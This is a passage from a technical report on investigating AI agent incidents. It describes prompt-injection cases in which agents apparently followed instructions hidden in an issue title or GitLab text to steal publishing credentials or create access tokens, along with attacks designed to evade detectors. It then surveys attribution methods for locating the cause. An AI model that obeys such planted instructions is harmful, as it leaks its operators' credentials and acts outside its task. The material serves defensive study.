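Even if the agent did obey the title, the person behind glthub-actions may not have published the package. Bargury investigated with Raptor, a security tool that runs on Claude Code. Raptor's draft report raised the possibility that a third party had obtained the stolen token. It rated the claim that glthub-actions published the release as low confidence, because no direct evidence linked the account to npm. Bargury's report, published the next day, attributes the theft and the release to that account with high confidence but cites no new record connecting the account to them.

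Somebody else could also have exploited the same flaw. It existed for 50 days, and Khan's test repository displayed the technique for much of that time. The token could also have leaked without involving the agent, for instance from a maintainer's computer. The published records do not rule this out, but they contain no sign of it.

The timing suggests that the publishing credentials were stolen through the nightly builds. The suspicious failures began three days after issue 8904, while glthub-actions was still active, and affected jobs with access to those credentials. The anonymous email of 10 February slightly supports this, because its sender was right that the npm token still worked when Cline believed it didn't. But Khan had publicly named the credentials a day earlier, so the sender could have been guessing. By Cline's account, the sender was also wrong about OpenVSX, whose token Cline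 had already replaced.

Theft through the agent best explains these records taken together, but it is still an inference. There is particularly little evidence that the agent's job altered the cache.

The investigation also produced a false lead. In an early version of its report, Raptor concluded with high confidence that the attack was a controlled demonstration and linked glthub-actions to Khan with medium confidence, based on similarities in timing and technique. Khan then identified two other accounts as his and said glthub-actions was not, and Bargury had the report corrected. Bargury also noticed that Raptor had listed an address from Khan's tests among the signs of the attack. The attacker had copied Khan's wording, so matching text could help explain where the method came from but not who had used it.

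### How the accounts describe the disputed steps

Rizwan writes that an attacker "could" alter the cache and reach the publishing credentials, then discusses the release. He does not claim to have a record of the intruder taking those steps. The Hacker News (2026) describes the same possible sequence and adds that "this is exactly what happened". Bargury's first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, similarly calls issue 8904 the confirmed point of entry.

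More cautious wording fits the evidence better. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the actor "reportedly" exploited the agent, and Gooding's title, *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised via Suspected Cache Poisoning Attack*, describes the cache poisoning as "suspected."

Outside parties may have held the records needed to settle the matter. GitHub might be able to identify the job that wrote the altered cache files, and npm might know which internet address the intruder used to publish. Anthropic would have received the agent's context and produced its replies. If the 30-day default retention that Ezell and colleagues reported still applied, Anthropic would have kept the 28 January text until about 27 February, ten days after the release and three days after Cline published its post-mortem. The post-mortem does not say whether Cline asked Anthropic for the text.

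## Measuring which passage in the context caused an action

If Cline had saved everything its agent read on 28 January, investigators could have calculated how much the issue's title contributed to the agent's next command. Researchers call this context attribution. It scores each passage in the context for its contribution to one output, so investigators can pick out a few possible causes from what may be hundreds of passages.

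### The task

Suppose a model receives a request and a context of *n* passages, and produces an output. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines the investigator's task as finding the *K* passages that contributed most to that output. It gives an example that involved no attacker, in which Google's AI search suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because its context included a joke comment from Reddit.

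An agent's output is a single step, such as a tool call, and the investigator has to decide which part of the call to score. In the GitLab theft, scoring the outside address would show only where the agent copied it from. To learn why the agent sent anything at all, the investigator should score the choice of tool.

Most scores use the probability of the output. Models write in tokens (pieces of words, unrelated to access tokens) and assign a probability to every possible next token. An investigator can give the model the context followed by the recorded output, read off the probability of each token in that output and multiply:

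P(output | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

The investigator first computes the probability that the model assigns to the action given the full context, which takes one model call and involves no randomness. The investigator then repeats the calculation with some passages removed and measures how much the probability changes.

### Three ways to score a passage

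Let v(S) be the probability of the recorded output when the model has the user's request and only the passages in the set S.

- **Passage alone:** v(passage i). This takes *n* model calls.
- **Leave-one-out:** v(all passages) − v(all passages except i). This takes *n* + 1 calls.
- **Shapley value:** the sum, over every set S of the other passages, of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], where s is the number of passages in S. This takes 2ⁿ calls.

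The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. If passages are added to an empty context one at a time, the Shapley value of passage i is how much adding it raises the probability of the action, averaged over all possible orders.

With 200 passages, the first score takes 200 calls and the second takes 201. An exact Shapley value would take 2²⁰⁰ calls, so researchers estimate it from a sample of random orders. Twenty orders of 200 passages take about 4,000 calls.

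### An example with four passages

All the numbers in this example are invented. The GitLab agent has four passages in its context: a bug description, the hidden instruction, a style guide, and a help page on creating access tokens. The output is the call that creates the access token. The bug description and the style guide make no difference to its probability, which depends on the other two:

| Hidden instruction | Help page | Probability of the call |
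|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0.02 |
| Absent | Present | 0.02 |
| Present | Absent | 0.50 |
| Present | Present | 0.80 |

The three methods give these scores:

| Passage | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug description | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Style guide | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Help page | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The hidden instruction raises the probability by 0.48 if it is added before the help page and by 0.78 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.63. All three methods rank the instruction first, but they score the help page differently because it matters only in combination with the instruction. Scoring each passage alone misses this combined effect. Leave-one-out counts it twice, so its scores add up to 1.08. The Shapley values add up to 0.78, which is how much the four passages together raise the probability.

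Now suppose the attacker repeats the instruction in a comment, and the second copy adds nothing once the model has read the first:

| Passage | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in the issue | 0.50 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Copy in the comment | 0.50 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Help page | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Like the but-for test, leave-one-out fails when causes are duplicated, so it gives neither copy any credit. An investigator who relied on it would blame the help page. (With a real model, the copies would probably get a small score, since repetition usually has some effect.) The other two methods avoid this error because they also test each copy in contexts without the other.

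Shapley values can also mislead here, because they divide the credit among the copies. With three copies, each would score 0.185 and the harmless help page 0.225, so the help page would again rank first. Investigators should therefore treat passages with the same content as one passage. Scored this way, the copies get 0.63, the same as the single instruction did.

### TracLLM: searching a long context

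TracLLM reduces the number of calls by scoring groups of passages before individual ones. With 200 passages and *K* set to five, it works like this:

1. Split the context in half, and keep splitting until there are more than five groups. This gives eight groups of 25 passages.
2. Score each group as if it were a single passage.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
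4. Split each remaining group in half and score the halves.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until five single passages remain.

The search needs at most 58 group scores, compared with 200 scores for individual passages. But it can't recover a passage discarded in an early round.

Wang and colleagues changed the scores in two ways. They average only the largest 20 percent of the rises in probability, because a passage that works in combination with others adds little in most orders. They also calculate all three kinds of score and use the highest. Both changes help the search find the right passages, but the scores no longer add up to a total. Investigators can use them to rank passages but should not report them as shares of the blame.

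A mathematical proof shows that TracLLM with exact Shapley values will find every responsible passage, if *K* is large enough, when the output appears only if all the responsible passages are present or when it appears whenever any one of them is. The example with two copies fits neither situation, because the most likely way for the theft to happen required the help page and either copy.

The main tests covered prompt injection and knowledge corruption, in which an attacker plants false information. For prompt injection, the researchers took 100 long documents from each of three datasets (MuSiQue, NarrativeQA and QMSum), whose average document lengths range from about 10,600 to 18,400 words. They inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places and divided the text into 100-word passages. For knowledge corruption, they used questions from NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.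 For each question, the model read 50 texts retrieved from a collection in which the attacker had planted five malicious texts.

The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Precision is the share of returned passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that the method returned.

| Method | MuSiQue: precision / recall | Seconds | HotpotQA: precision / recall | Seconds |
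|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 27 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 / 0.78 | 1,876 | 0.78 / 0.78 | 282 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 135 |

Leave-one-out failed because, as in the example, removing one copy left the others in the context. Scoring each passage alone did as well as TracLLM on MuSiQue because any one of the planted instructions could produce the wrong answer. It took a hundredth of the time because each call contains only 100 words of context.

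TracLLM's advantage appears when an action depends on two passages together. The researchers planted pairs in which one passage referred to information in the other. In the prompt injection version of this test, scoring each passage on its own found 14 percent of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95 percent. An investigator could reasonably start by scoring passages individually, which takes less compute, and use TracLLM if no single passage stands out.

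TracLLM always returns *K* passages, however many were responsible, so someone still has to read all of them to find the cause. When the researchers inserted only one instruction and *K* was five, recall was 0.93 but precision was 0.24, because most of the returned passages had to be harmless.

As a check, the researchers removed the five returned passages and ran the model again. With three instructions planted in each MuSiQue document, the model gave the attacker's answer in 3 percent of cases, down from 77 percent. This is a but-for test of the five passages as a group, so it does not establish that each of them mattered.

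Most of these tests involved short answers to questions, which are simpler than an agent's tool calls. One test used an agent that worked with health records and had 50 past experiences from its memory in its context. TracLLM found at least 98 percent of the malicious memories, and removing the passages it returned reduced the attacks' success rate from 74–93 percent to 0–7 percent.

Wang and colleagues offer their proof and results on 13 existing attacks as evidence of how TracLLM handles attackers who try to avoid detection. A test against someone who knows how TracLLM works and tries to defeat it would be stronger evidence. They also showed that asking a model to cite its sources is easy to defeat. GPT-4o's recall fell from 0.88 to 0.50 when malicious passages on NQ included a request not to cite them.

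TracLLM needs the probability the model assigns to a fixed output, which many commercial providers do not supply. When it is unavailable, the researchers instead let the model answer with different parts of the context and measure how closely each answer's wording matches the original output. They did this in the test with paired passages, which ran on GPT-4o-mini.

### AttnTrace: using attention weights

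*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights, which a model already computes when it processes text. These weights determine how much each earlier token influences the model's representation of a later one. AttnTrace feeds the context and the recorded output through a model and measures the attention from the output to each passage.

A plain average of the attention on a passage's tokens works poorly for two reasons. Most tokens carry little useful signal, so AttnTrace averages only the five with the most attention. Duplicate instructions also split attention between them, much as they split Shapley credit, so AttnTrace scores a random 40 percent of the passages at a time, repeats this 30 times and averages the results. Two copies of an instruction then split attention only in the samples that include both.

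On MuSiQue, AttnTrace reached a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.81 in 22 seconds. On HotpotQA, it reached 0.95 for both in 8 seconds, above TracLLM's 0.80.

The researchers also tested AttnTrace against an attack designed to evade it. They placed one malicious text in each context, optimised to produce a chosen answer while receiving as little of the model's attention as possible. AttnTrace identified the text every time the attack succeeded. In a second test, they split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them through the context. When set to return five passages, AttnTrace found 77 to 87 percent of the malicious passages, depending on the dataset.

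Only someone who can run a model can read its attention weights. For closed models such as GPT-5, AttnTrace used Llama 3.1 8B as a substitute. In one demonstration, GPT-4o-mini reviewed a scientific paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. AttnTrace, running on Llama, took 36 seconds and gave the passage with that instruction the highest score.

A high attention score is weaker evidence than a removal test, because a model could attend closely to a suspicious instruction and then refuse to follow it.

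### PromptLocate: finding the injected text

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for text that resembles an injection, without considering how the model responded to it. An investigator needs only the contaminated text and a small detection model, so the method works even if the operator no longer has access to the original model.

PromptLocate first splits the text into segments wherever the meaning changes sharply between neighbouring words. Starting from the first segment, it then looks for the shortest run of segments that the detector classifies as contaminated. It marks the last segment of that run, sets it aside and searches again. Testing runs of segments matters because, in one test, the detector missed 63 percent of contaminated segments when it checked them individually. Finally, PromptLocate checks for injected data, such as text the attacker wants the model to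 process, by looking for segments that make the text after them less probable.

The researchers tested PromptLocate on tool results from AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks in areas such as banking and travel. Depending on the area, precision ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 and recall from 0.73 to 0.96. They also designed eight attacks to evade the method. The attack that was hardest to locate mixed clean text into the injected data, but PromptLocate's result still overlapped closely with the true injection (0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1). In these tests, the data was already known to be contaminated. If an operator relies on an automatic detector to start the search, an attacker who fools the detector keeps the search from starting.

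PromptLocate may be unsuitable for long contexts. When Wang and colleagues tested it on MuSiQue for their AttnTrace paper, 1,093 of the 1,173 tokens it marked were clean. They suspect that its detector had not been trained on long texts. Jinyuan Jia co-wrote both papers, so the criticism comes partly from someone who worked on PromptLocate.

Another experiment shows that finding an injection does not prove it caused anything. Jia and colleagues planted three malicious reviews among ten for each of 30 products and asked a model to summarise them. One version of the attack changed the summary for only 30 percent of the products, but PromptLocate found 98 percent of the malicious reviews. Most of the reviews it found had therefore failed to achieve the attacker's goal.

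### CausalTrace: using only the trace

CausalTrace builds a causal model from the record of a run, without access to the original model or its probabilities. According to Mothukuri and Parizi, it traces untrusted content forward through the run and works backward from the harmful action. It then reports where the injection entered, the path it took and a confidence level. They also built CausalBench, a set of partly realistic agent runs labeled with their true causal links.

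Mothukuri and Parizi answer the but-for question with do-calculus, a set of rules for working out what an intervention would change without carrying it out. In the GitLab example, removing the hidden instruction from the graph leaves the access token with no connection to the user's request for a thumbs-up, which suggests that the agent would not have created the token without the instruction.

A wrong arrow in the graph produces a wrong answer, and an investigator had to infer several of the arrows in the GitLab example. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a complete trace may support several causal explanations. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) takes the stricter position, stated in its title, that investigators have to run the alternative.

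### Rerunning the agent without a passage

A rerun tests the agent's behaviour directly and counts every way of carrying out an action, whereas the probability scores apply to one exact wording of the output. As in the but-for test, the investigator compares how often the harmful action occurs with and without the suspect passage, restarting each run just after the passage entered the context. In the runs without the passage, harmless text of similar length should replace it, because deleting it would shorten the context, which can itself change the model's output. The investigator also has to decide beforehand what counts as the harmful action, for example creating any access token, and use copies of the outside services so that the reruns don't harm anyone.

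The number of reruns determines how much the difference means. If a and b are the two rates and m is the number of reruns of each version, an approximate 95 percent interval for the difference is:

(a − b) ± 1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/m + b(1 − b)/m]

Here are two invented results:

| Reruns of each version | Action with the passage | Action without it | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
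| 10 | 3 | 1 | 20 points | −14 to 54 points |
| 100 | 34 | 6 | 28 points | 18 to 38 points |

The first result is consistent with the passage having no effect, while the second is strong evidence that the passage makes the action more likely. The investigator can strengthen this evidence by replacing an unrelated passage, such as the style guide, and confirming that the rate stays near 34 percent. Reruns measure how often the action occurs, but they do not recover the original run.

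Investigators can test the user's request in the same way. *Causal Armor* (Kim, Wallis and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful injection as one in which the user's request no longer decisively supports the agent's action. If the GitLab agent creates access tokens just as often when investigators replace the request for a thumbs-up, that request was not its reason for creating them, although it did lead the agent to the page.

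*CausalFlow* (2026) is one of two methods from that year that apply reruns to an agent's own steps. It replaces one step in a failed run, reruns the later steps and checks whether the run now succeeds. It tries several replacements and counts the step as responsible if any of them works. This can mislead when later steps vary at random. Suppose the run would succeed 20 percent of the time whatever happened at that step. With five independent replacements, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, so an irrelevant step would usually be counted as responsible.

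*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead has the agent redo a step and measures how the whole distribution of outcomes shifts, which is closer to the comparison of rates above. Its tests used synthetic failures with known causes, so its accuracy on real incidents is still uncertain.

### What a high score proves

The methods need different evidence, and a high score means something different in each:

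| Method | What the investigator needs | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Passage alone, leave-one-out, Shapley, TracLLM | Context, output and token probabilities, or many new answers from the model | The passage makes the recorded output more probable |
| AttnTrace | Context, output and a model whose attention weights are readable | The model attends to the passage when processing the output |
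| PromptLocate | The suspect text and a detection model | The passage looks like an injection |
| CausalTrace | The trace | The graph connects the passage to the action |
| Reruns | Context, original model and harness, copies of outside services | The agent acts this way more often with the passage |

**The model version has been withdrawn.** A substitute model can still find passages that may have caused the action. When Wang and colleagues used AttnTrace on Llama to examine GPT-5's answers, it found 92 percent of the malicious passages. Removing the returned passages cut the attack's success rate from 60 percent to zero, but that test used GPT-5 itself, and investigators can't run the same check on a withdrawn model. The planted instructions were explicit, so two models could easily react to them in the same way. A substitute is less reliable if the original model misread an ambiguous sentence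 that other models would understand. In that case, a high score is a reason to look for other evidence about the passage.

**The saved context may be incomplete.** These methods can rank only the passages that the operator saved. If the GitLab issue were missing from the log, TracLLM would still return five passages from what remained. Reruns can reveal the problem. If the agent never creates an access token in 100 reruns of the saved context, the true rate of that action in that context is probably below about 3 percent. Either the original action was rare, or it depended on something missing from the reconstruction, such as the issue's text, the system prompt or the right model version.

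**The cause is spread over many steps.** The GitLab agent may have written itself a plan after reading the issue. If an investigator removes the issue and restarts the run just before the web request, they may see almost no change, because the plan is still in the context. The investigator therefore also has to score the plan, and then the passages that led to it. The same applies to a summary written during compaction.

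Each link in such a chain adds uncertainty, so the investigator should finish with a rerun that starts before the agent wrote the plan and continues to the point of the harmful action. This tests the whole chain at once, but the agent may take a new path and request pages that the operator never saved. If several passages each raise the rate of the action by only a few percentage points, the investigator should test them as a group and may have to report a combined cause.

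## Finding the decisive step when several agents share a task

Context attribution starts from a step that investigators already want to explain. When several agents share a task, investigators must first find that step. One agent may search the web, another may do the calculations and a third may check the answer, so a mistake can pass through several agents before anyone notices it. Failure attribution is the work of identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step, although researchers define that step in different ways.

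### The 2025 starting point

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 logs of 127 multi-agent systems failing to answer questions. An algorithm assembled a separate team of agents for each of 126 questions, and the logs from these teams are 5 to 10 steps long. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand, and are up to 130 steps long.

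Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named one agent, one step and a reason, and noted any doubt. The work took about 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. Since each log first went to a single expert, the final consensus does not show how often three people working separately would have chosen the same step.

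Zhang and colleagues then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to find the labelled agent and step in three ways:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Halving:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

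| Method | Correct agent | Correct step | Tokens per long log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | None |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |

The percentages are averages over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question. The best results, 53.5 percent for identifying the agent and 14.2 percent for identifying the step, came from different methods. A model that reads everything at once can compare the agents' conduct but has trouble locating an exact place in a long text. A model that reads step by step may stop at a harmless mistake before reaching the serious one.

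Reading the whole log at once still helped narrow the search. On the long logs, it came within five steps of the labeled step in 43 percent of cases. But on logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

Newer models do much better without any special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports how several of them performed on Who&When logs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52 percent of the short logs and 36 percent of the long ones. On the long logs, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 found the exact step in 39 percent, and Opus 5 found the responsible agent in 82 percent. Judging from the percentages, the researchers tested only 28 long logs, so the difference between 36 and 39 percent is a single log. An investigator who relied on any of these models for a long log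 would still examine the wrong step more often than not.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

For Zhang and colleagues, the decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the task. This is a but-for test applied to an agent's action:

decisive step = the earliest step t where a correct action at t turns failure into success

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return instead. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and labelled each run by this rule:

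decisive step = the earliest step t after which every feasible continuation fails

The two definitions can name different steps and blame different agents. Suppose a company's agents have to pay an invoice for £14,800. One agent reads the invoice, another makes the payment and a third has the job of checking the draft payment against the invoice:

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting this step prevent the wrong payment? | Could a later step still prevent it? |
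|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Asks the reader for the total | There is nothing to correct | Yes |
| 2 | Reader | Reports £41,800 | Yes | Yes, the checker could |
| 3 | Payer | Drafts a payment of £41,800 | There is nothing to correct: it used the figure it received | Yes, the checker could |
| 4 | Checker | Compares the draft with the invoice and approves it | Yes | No |
| 5 | Payer | Sends £41,800 | There is nothing to correct: it had approval | No |

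Correcting either the reader's or the checker's mistake would have prevented the wrong payment. Zhang and colleagues' definition selects the earlier mistake, so the decisive step is step 2 and the reader is responsible. Chen and colleagues' definition selects step 4 and makes the checker responsible, because the run was still recoverable until the checker approved the draft. Without a checker, both definitions would select step 2.

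Both definitions are useful, because step 2 shows where the wrong figure came from and step 4 shows which safeguard should have stopped it. An investigator of a real payment should report both steps, much as an account of the GitLab theft needs to include the trigger and the enabling conditions.

Both definitions also depend on judgement. A language model can write almost anything, so the payer might in principle have noticed the error at step 5 and refused to pay. Chen and colleagues deal with this by considering each agent's role. By that standard the checker is to blame, because checking was its job. An investigator therefore needs to know what each agent was supposed to do as well as what it did.

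Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that once a mistake is corrected, the later steps are correct too. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, instead describe a test in which the system runs again from the corrected step and may make new mistakes. The difference matters when there are two independent errors. Suppose the reader gets the figure wrong and the payer also selects euros instead of pounds. If the payer repeats its error in the rerun, correcting the reader does not produce the right payment. Correcting the payer alone doesn't either, because the figure is still wrong, so no single step passes the test.

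The experts who labelled Who&When followed guidelines to choose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, and then a step by that agent, rather than applying the formal definition mechanically. An expert who thought the checker's mistake was worse than the reader's could have labelled step 4.

### Full and partial traces

Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not the full context the agent had at the time. Chen and colleagues estimate that the missing context makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 percent of its cases. TraceElephant also includes the inputs to every step and metadata such as the agents' instructions, their tools and the system's code.

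To measure how much these records help, Chen and colleagues removed them and repeated the search. They used an agent running on GPT-4o that could look through the outputs of a run and open individual steps:

| Records available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report that the full trace improved step accuracy by 76 percent in relative terms, or 13 percentage points. Even with every record, the agent chose the wrong step in 70 percent of cases.

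Investigators need to see an agent's inputs more for finding the decisive step than for finding the responsible agent. They can often tell from the outputs that, for example, the web-browsing agent did poorly. To decide whether it made the mistake at step 9 or was already working from a false premise, they have to read what it received at that step.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One runs. GPT-4o identified the decisive step in 52 percent of cases when that step was in the last third of the run, but in only 8 percent when it was in the first third. A poor plan may look reasonable until a later search fails, while a late error more often leaves a visible contradiction.

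Chen and colleagues also tested reruns. Their system proposed up to three suspect steps, replayed the run to each one and changed that step's input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake. It then checked the next three steps for signs that the problem had gone. Step accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, or about seven more correct answers in 220 cases. The reruns stopped too early to show whether the task would have succeeded.

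People find the task difficult too. The annotators' initial agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. A program's answer may therefore differ from the label but match the step that one of the experts would have chosen.

### What a model's internal state reveals about the mistake

When a model identifies the wrong step, it may have failed to detect the mistake, or it may have detected signs of it without using them in its answer. Zheng and colleagues investigated this in seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They studied the model that reads the log afterwards, not the agents that made the mistakes.

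They gave each model a log and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each step a score by taking a weighted sum of these numbers. The probe learned from labelled logs to give the decisive step a high score. On new logs, the researchers took the step with the highest score as the probe's answer and compared it with what the model wrote when asked directly:

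| Method | Correct step, short logs | Correct step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three ways of asking | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Linear probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |

The ranges cover the seven models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the mistake that they do not express, and call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

Grafting is their attempt to get that information into the model's answer. Using labelled logs, they looked for attention heads, the components that compute a model's attention weights, that usually paid most attention to the decisive step. They also looked for heads that strongly influenced which step number the model wrote. On a new log, the first group of heads votes for a step, and the researchers adjust the second group to favour the step with the most votes. This improved step accuracy over the best way of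 asking for all seven models, on both short and long logs. Grafting did not always improve accuracy in identifying the agent. For the largest model on the long logs, agent accuracy was 32 percent with grafting and 64 percent with the best way of asking.

The word "knows" overstates the evidence. The probe was trained on labelled logs, while the models answered without that training, so the probe may have learned patterns in the data, such as the kinds of step that experts tend to blame. A useful test would be to train a classifier on the same labels using only the wording and position of each step. If it did as well as the probe, the hidden states would add little information.

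For now, an investigator would get better results by asking a large model directly. In the study, Opus 5 identified both the responsible agent and the exact step more often than any probe or graft, on short and long logs.

### DeFA: following a mistake through the log

One of the strongest 2026 results on Who&When comes from Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*. Their method found the right agent in 72.3 percent of the 184 logs and the exact step in 52.7 percent. It ran on the language model GLM-5.2, which found the step in only 17.9 percent of the logs when it read each one all at once. DeFA works in four stages:

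1. It links each step to the earlier steps it depends on. Some links follow from the system's message format, such as a request and its result. A language model infers others, such as a calculation that uses a figure from an earlier table.
2. The model marks steps that may have violated the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each suspect step got its information and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected the problem.
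4. It compares the candidates and chooses the one whose correction would have made the task succeed.

In one Who&When log, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A web agent retrieved a table at step 12, an assistant compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The table listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the assistant left it out and included the film below it. DeFA linked the three steps and identified step 16 as the decisive error, as the experts did. The web agent had supplied the right information, and the final step only repeated the wrong count.

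The links between steps account for much of DeFA's accuracy. When Deng and colleagues removed these links from the last stage but kept the same candidates, step accuracy fell to 40.2 percent. The candidates included the right step in 83.2 percent of logs, but in about 30 percent of all logs, DeFA chose another step even though the right one was a candidate. On logs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the right step only 17.2 percent of the time.

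DeFA also asks the model to judge, without rerunning the system, whether a correction would have worked. The model's answer is best treated as a hypothesis, which an investigator can test with reruns.

Higher scores have come from easier tests. DeFA found the decisive step in 80.3 percent of 300 logs from Who&When Pro, a later set in which researchers planted the errors. The method in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks steps by the words and short strings of characters they contain. It found the exact step in 90.9 percent of Who&When Pro logs but in only 27.1 percent of the natural failures in TraceElephant. Jin and colleagues' method had a similar drop, from 91.4 percent on Who&When Pro to 35.7 and 27.0 percent on two parts of TraceElephant.

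Planted errors may have distinctive wording that a program can learn to recognise. Log length probably also affects scores, since Duan and colleagues' Who&When Pro logs average about 6 candidate steps and their TraceElephant logs about 27. In either case, a score of 90 percent on planted errors is weak evidence of how well a method would perform in a real investigation.

### What a handoff must preserve

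A handoff occurs when one agent passes a task, message or result to another. To trace blame across a handoff, an investigator needs the text the sender wrote, the text in the receiver's context, and the source the receiver relied on.

The text sent and the text received may differ, because the harness can shorten, summarise or reformat a message on the way. In the invoice example, three different faults could lead to the same wrong draft:

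| Reader's message | Figure in the payer's context | Payer's draft | Where the figure went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| £41,800 | £41,800 | £41,800 | At the reader, or before it |
| £14,800 | £41,800 | £41,800 | Between the two agents |
| £14,800 | £14,800 | £41,800 | At the payer |

An investigator who has only the agents' outputs cannot see the second column, so the last two cases look identical, and the investigator might blame the payer for a fault in the harness.

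Investigators can also use the same record to rule out the checker as the cause. If the harness sent the checker the draft but not the invoice, the checker could not have noticed the wrong figure. The fault then lies with whatever assembled the checker's context, and a stricter instruction to the checker would not prevent another wrong payment.

Investigators need the third record when the receiver has more than one possible source. Suppose the reader sent the payer the correct figure, but the payer's context also contained an old email that mentioned £41,800. If the payer used £41,800, that suggests it relied on the email. If the reader's message and the email both said £41,800, the figure alone would not show which one the payer used. The investigator could change the figure in one source to, say, £41,937, rerun the payer and see which figure it uses. The payer could also cite its source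 when it writes the draft, which would save time, although the citation might be wrong.

Every message should keep a record of its original source through each handoff. Otherwise, an instruction that a sub-agent copied from the GitLab issue would look like an ordinary message from the sub-agent in the parent agent's context, and an investigator would need matching identifiers in both logs to trace it back to the issue.

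*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses handoffs to reduce how much text a model has to read. The method starts with the agent that produced the final result and works backward. It links steps where one agent assigns work to another, mentions another or speaks after another. It also links steps that share a number, identifier or distinctive text, but ignores text that was already in the task because every agent may repeat it. The model then reads the linked steps in detail and a brief outline of the rest.

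Luo and colleagues tested this on Who&When and on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 logs that average 156 steps. With two models, step accuracy was 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points above the best of ten earlier methods, which did not include DeFA, and the method used 66 to 90 percent fewer tokens. The reduction in tokens matters more than the small gain in accuracy because it makes searching long logs practical. But repeated text is an imperfect guide to what an agent used. If one agent writes "£14,800" and the next writes "just under fifteen thousand pounds", a search for matching text may miss the connection.

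### Harm without a single culprit

All of these scores measure agreement with a label, and the label usually names one culprit. Under the Who&When guidelines, experts had to choose one agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. This rule makes methods easy to score, but an investigator who follows it may blame an agent that did nothing wrong.

Some failures result from the system as a whole. Suppose a coordinator asks one agent to collect customers' addresses and another to publish a report on the project. The first agent puts the addresses in a shared folder, and the second publishes the folder's contents. Nobody told the second agent that the addresses were private. Both agents followed their instructions, and a change at any of several steps would have prevented the leak. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 multi-agent traces in which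 poor coordination and flawed system design were as harmful as individual model errors.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) partly addresses this problem by combining several annotators' views and allowing more than one step in a run to count as contributing to the failure. An investigator can then report both the reader's wrong figure and the checker's approval without choosing one as the decisive step.

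These benchmarks also contain only failed tasks, but an agent can cause harm while completing its task. In the GitLab theft, the agent might have stolen the token and then added the thumbs-up as the user asked. The benchmark would score that task as a success, so there would be no failure to attribute. An investigator would have to define the theft as the failure before looking for a decisive step.

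Even then, the decisive step would be one of the agent's own actions, such as opening the tokens page. Jin and colleagues consider only a model's actions as candidates, and Luo and colleagues treat a tool's output as part of the step that called the tool. The hidden instruction could therefore never be the decisive step, although it triggered the theft. After finding the agent's first harmful step, investigators still have to examine its context to learn what led to it.

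## Examining a computer that ran an agent: the OpenClaw study

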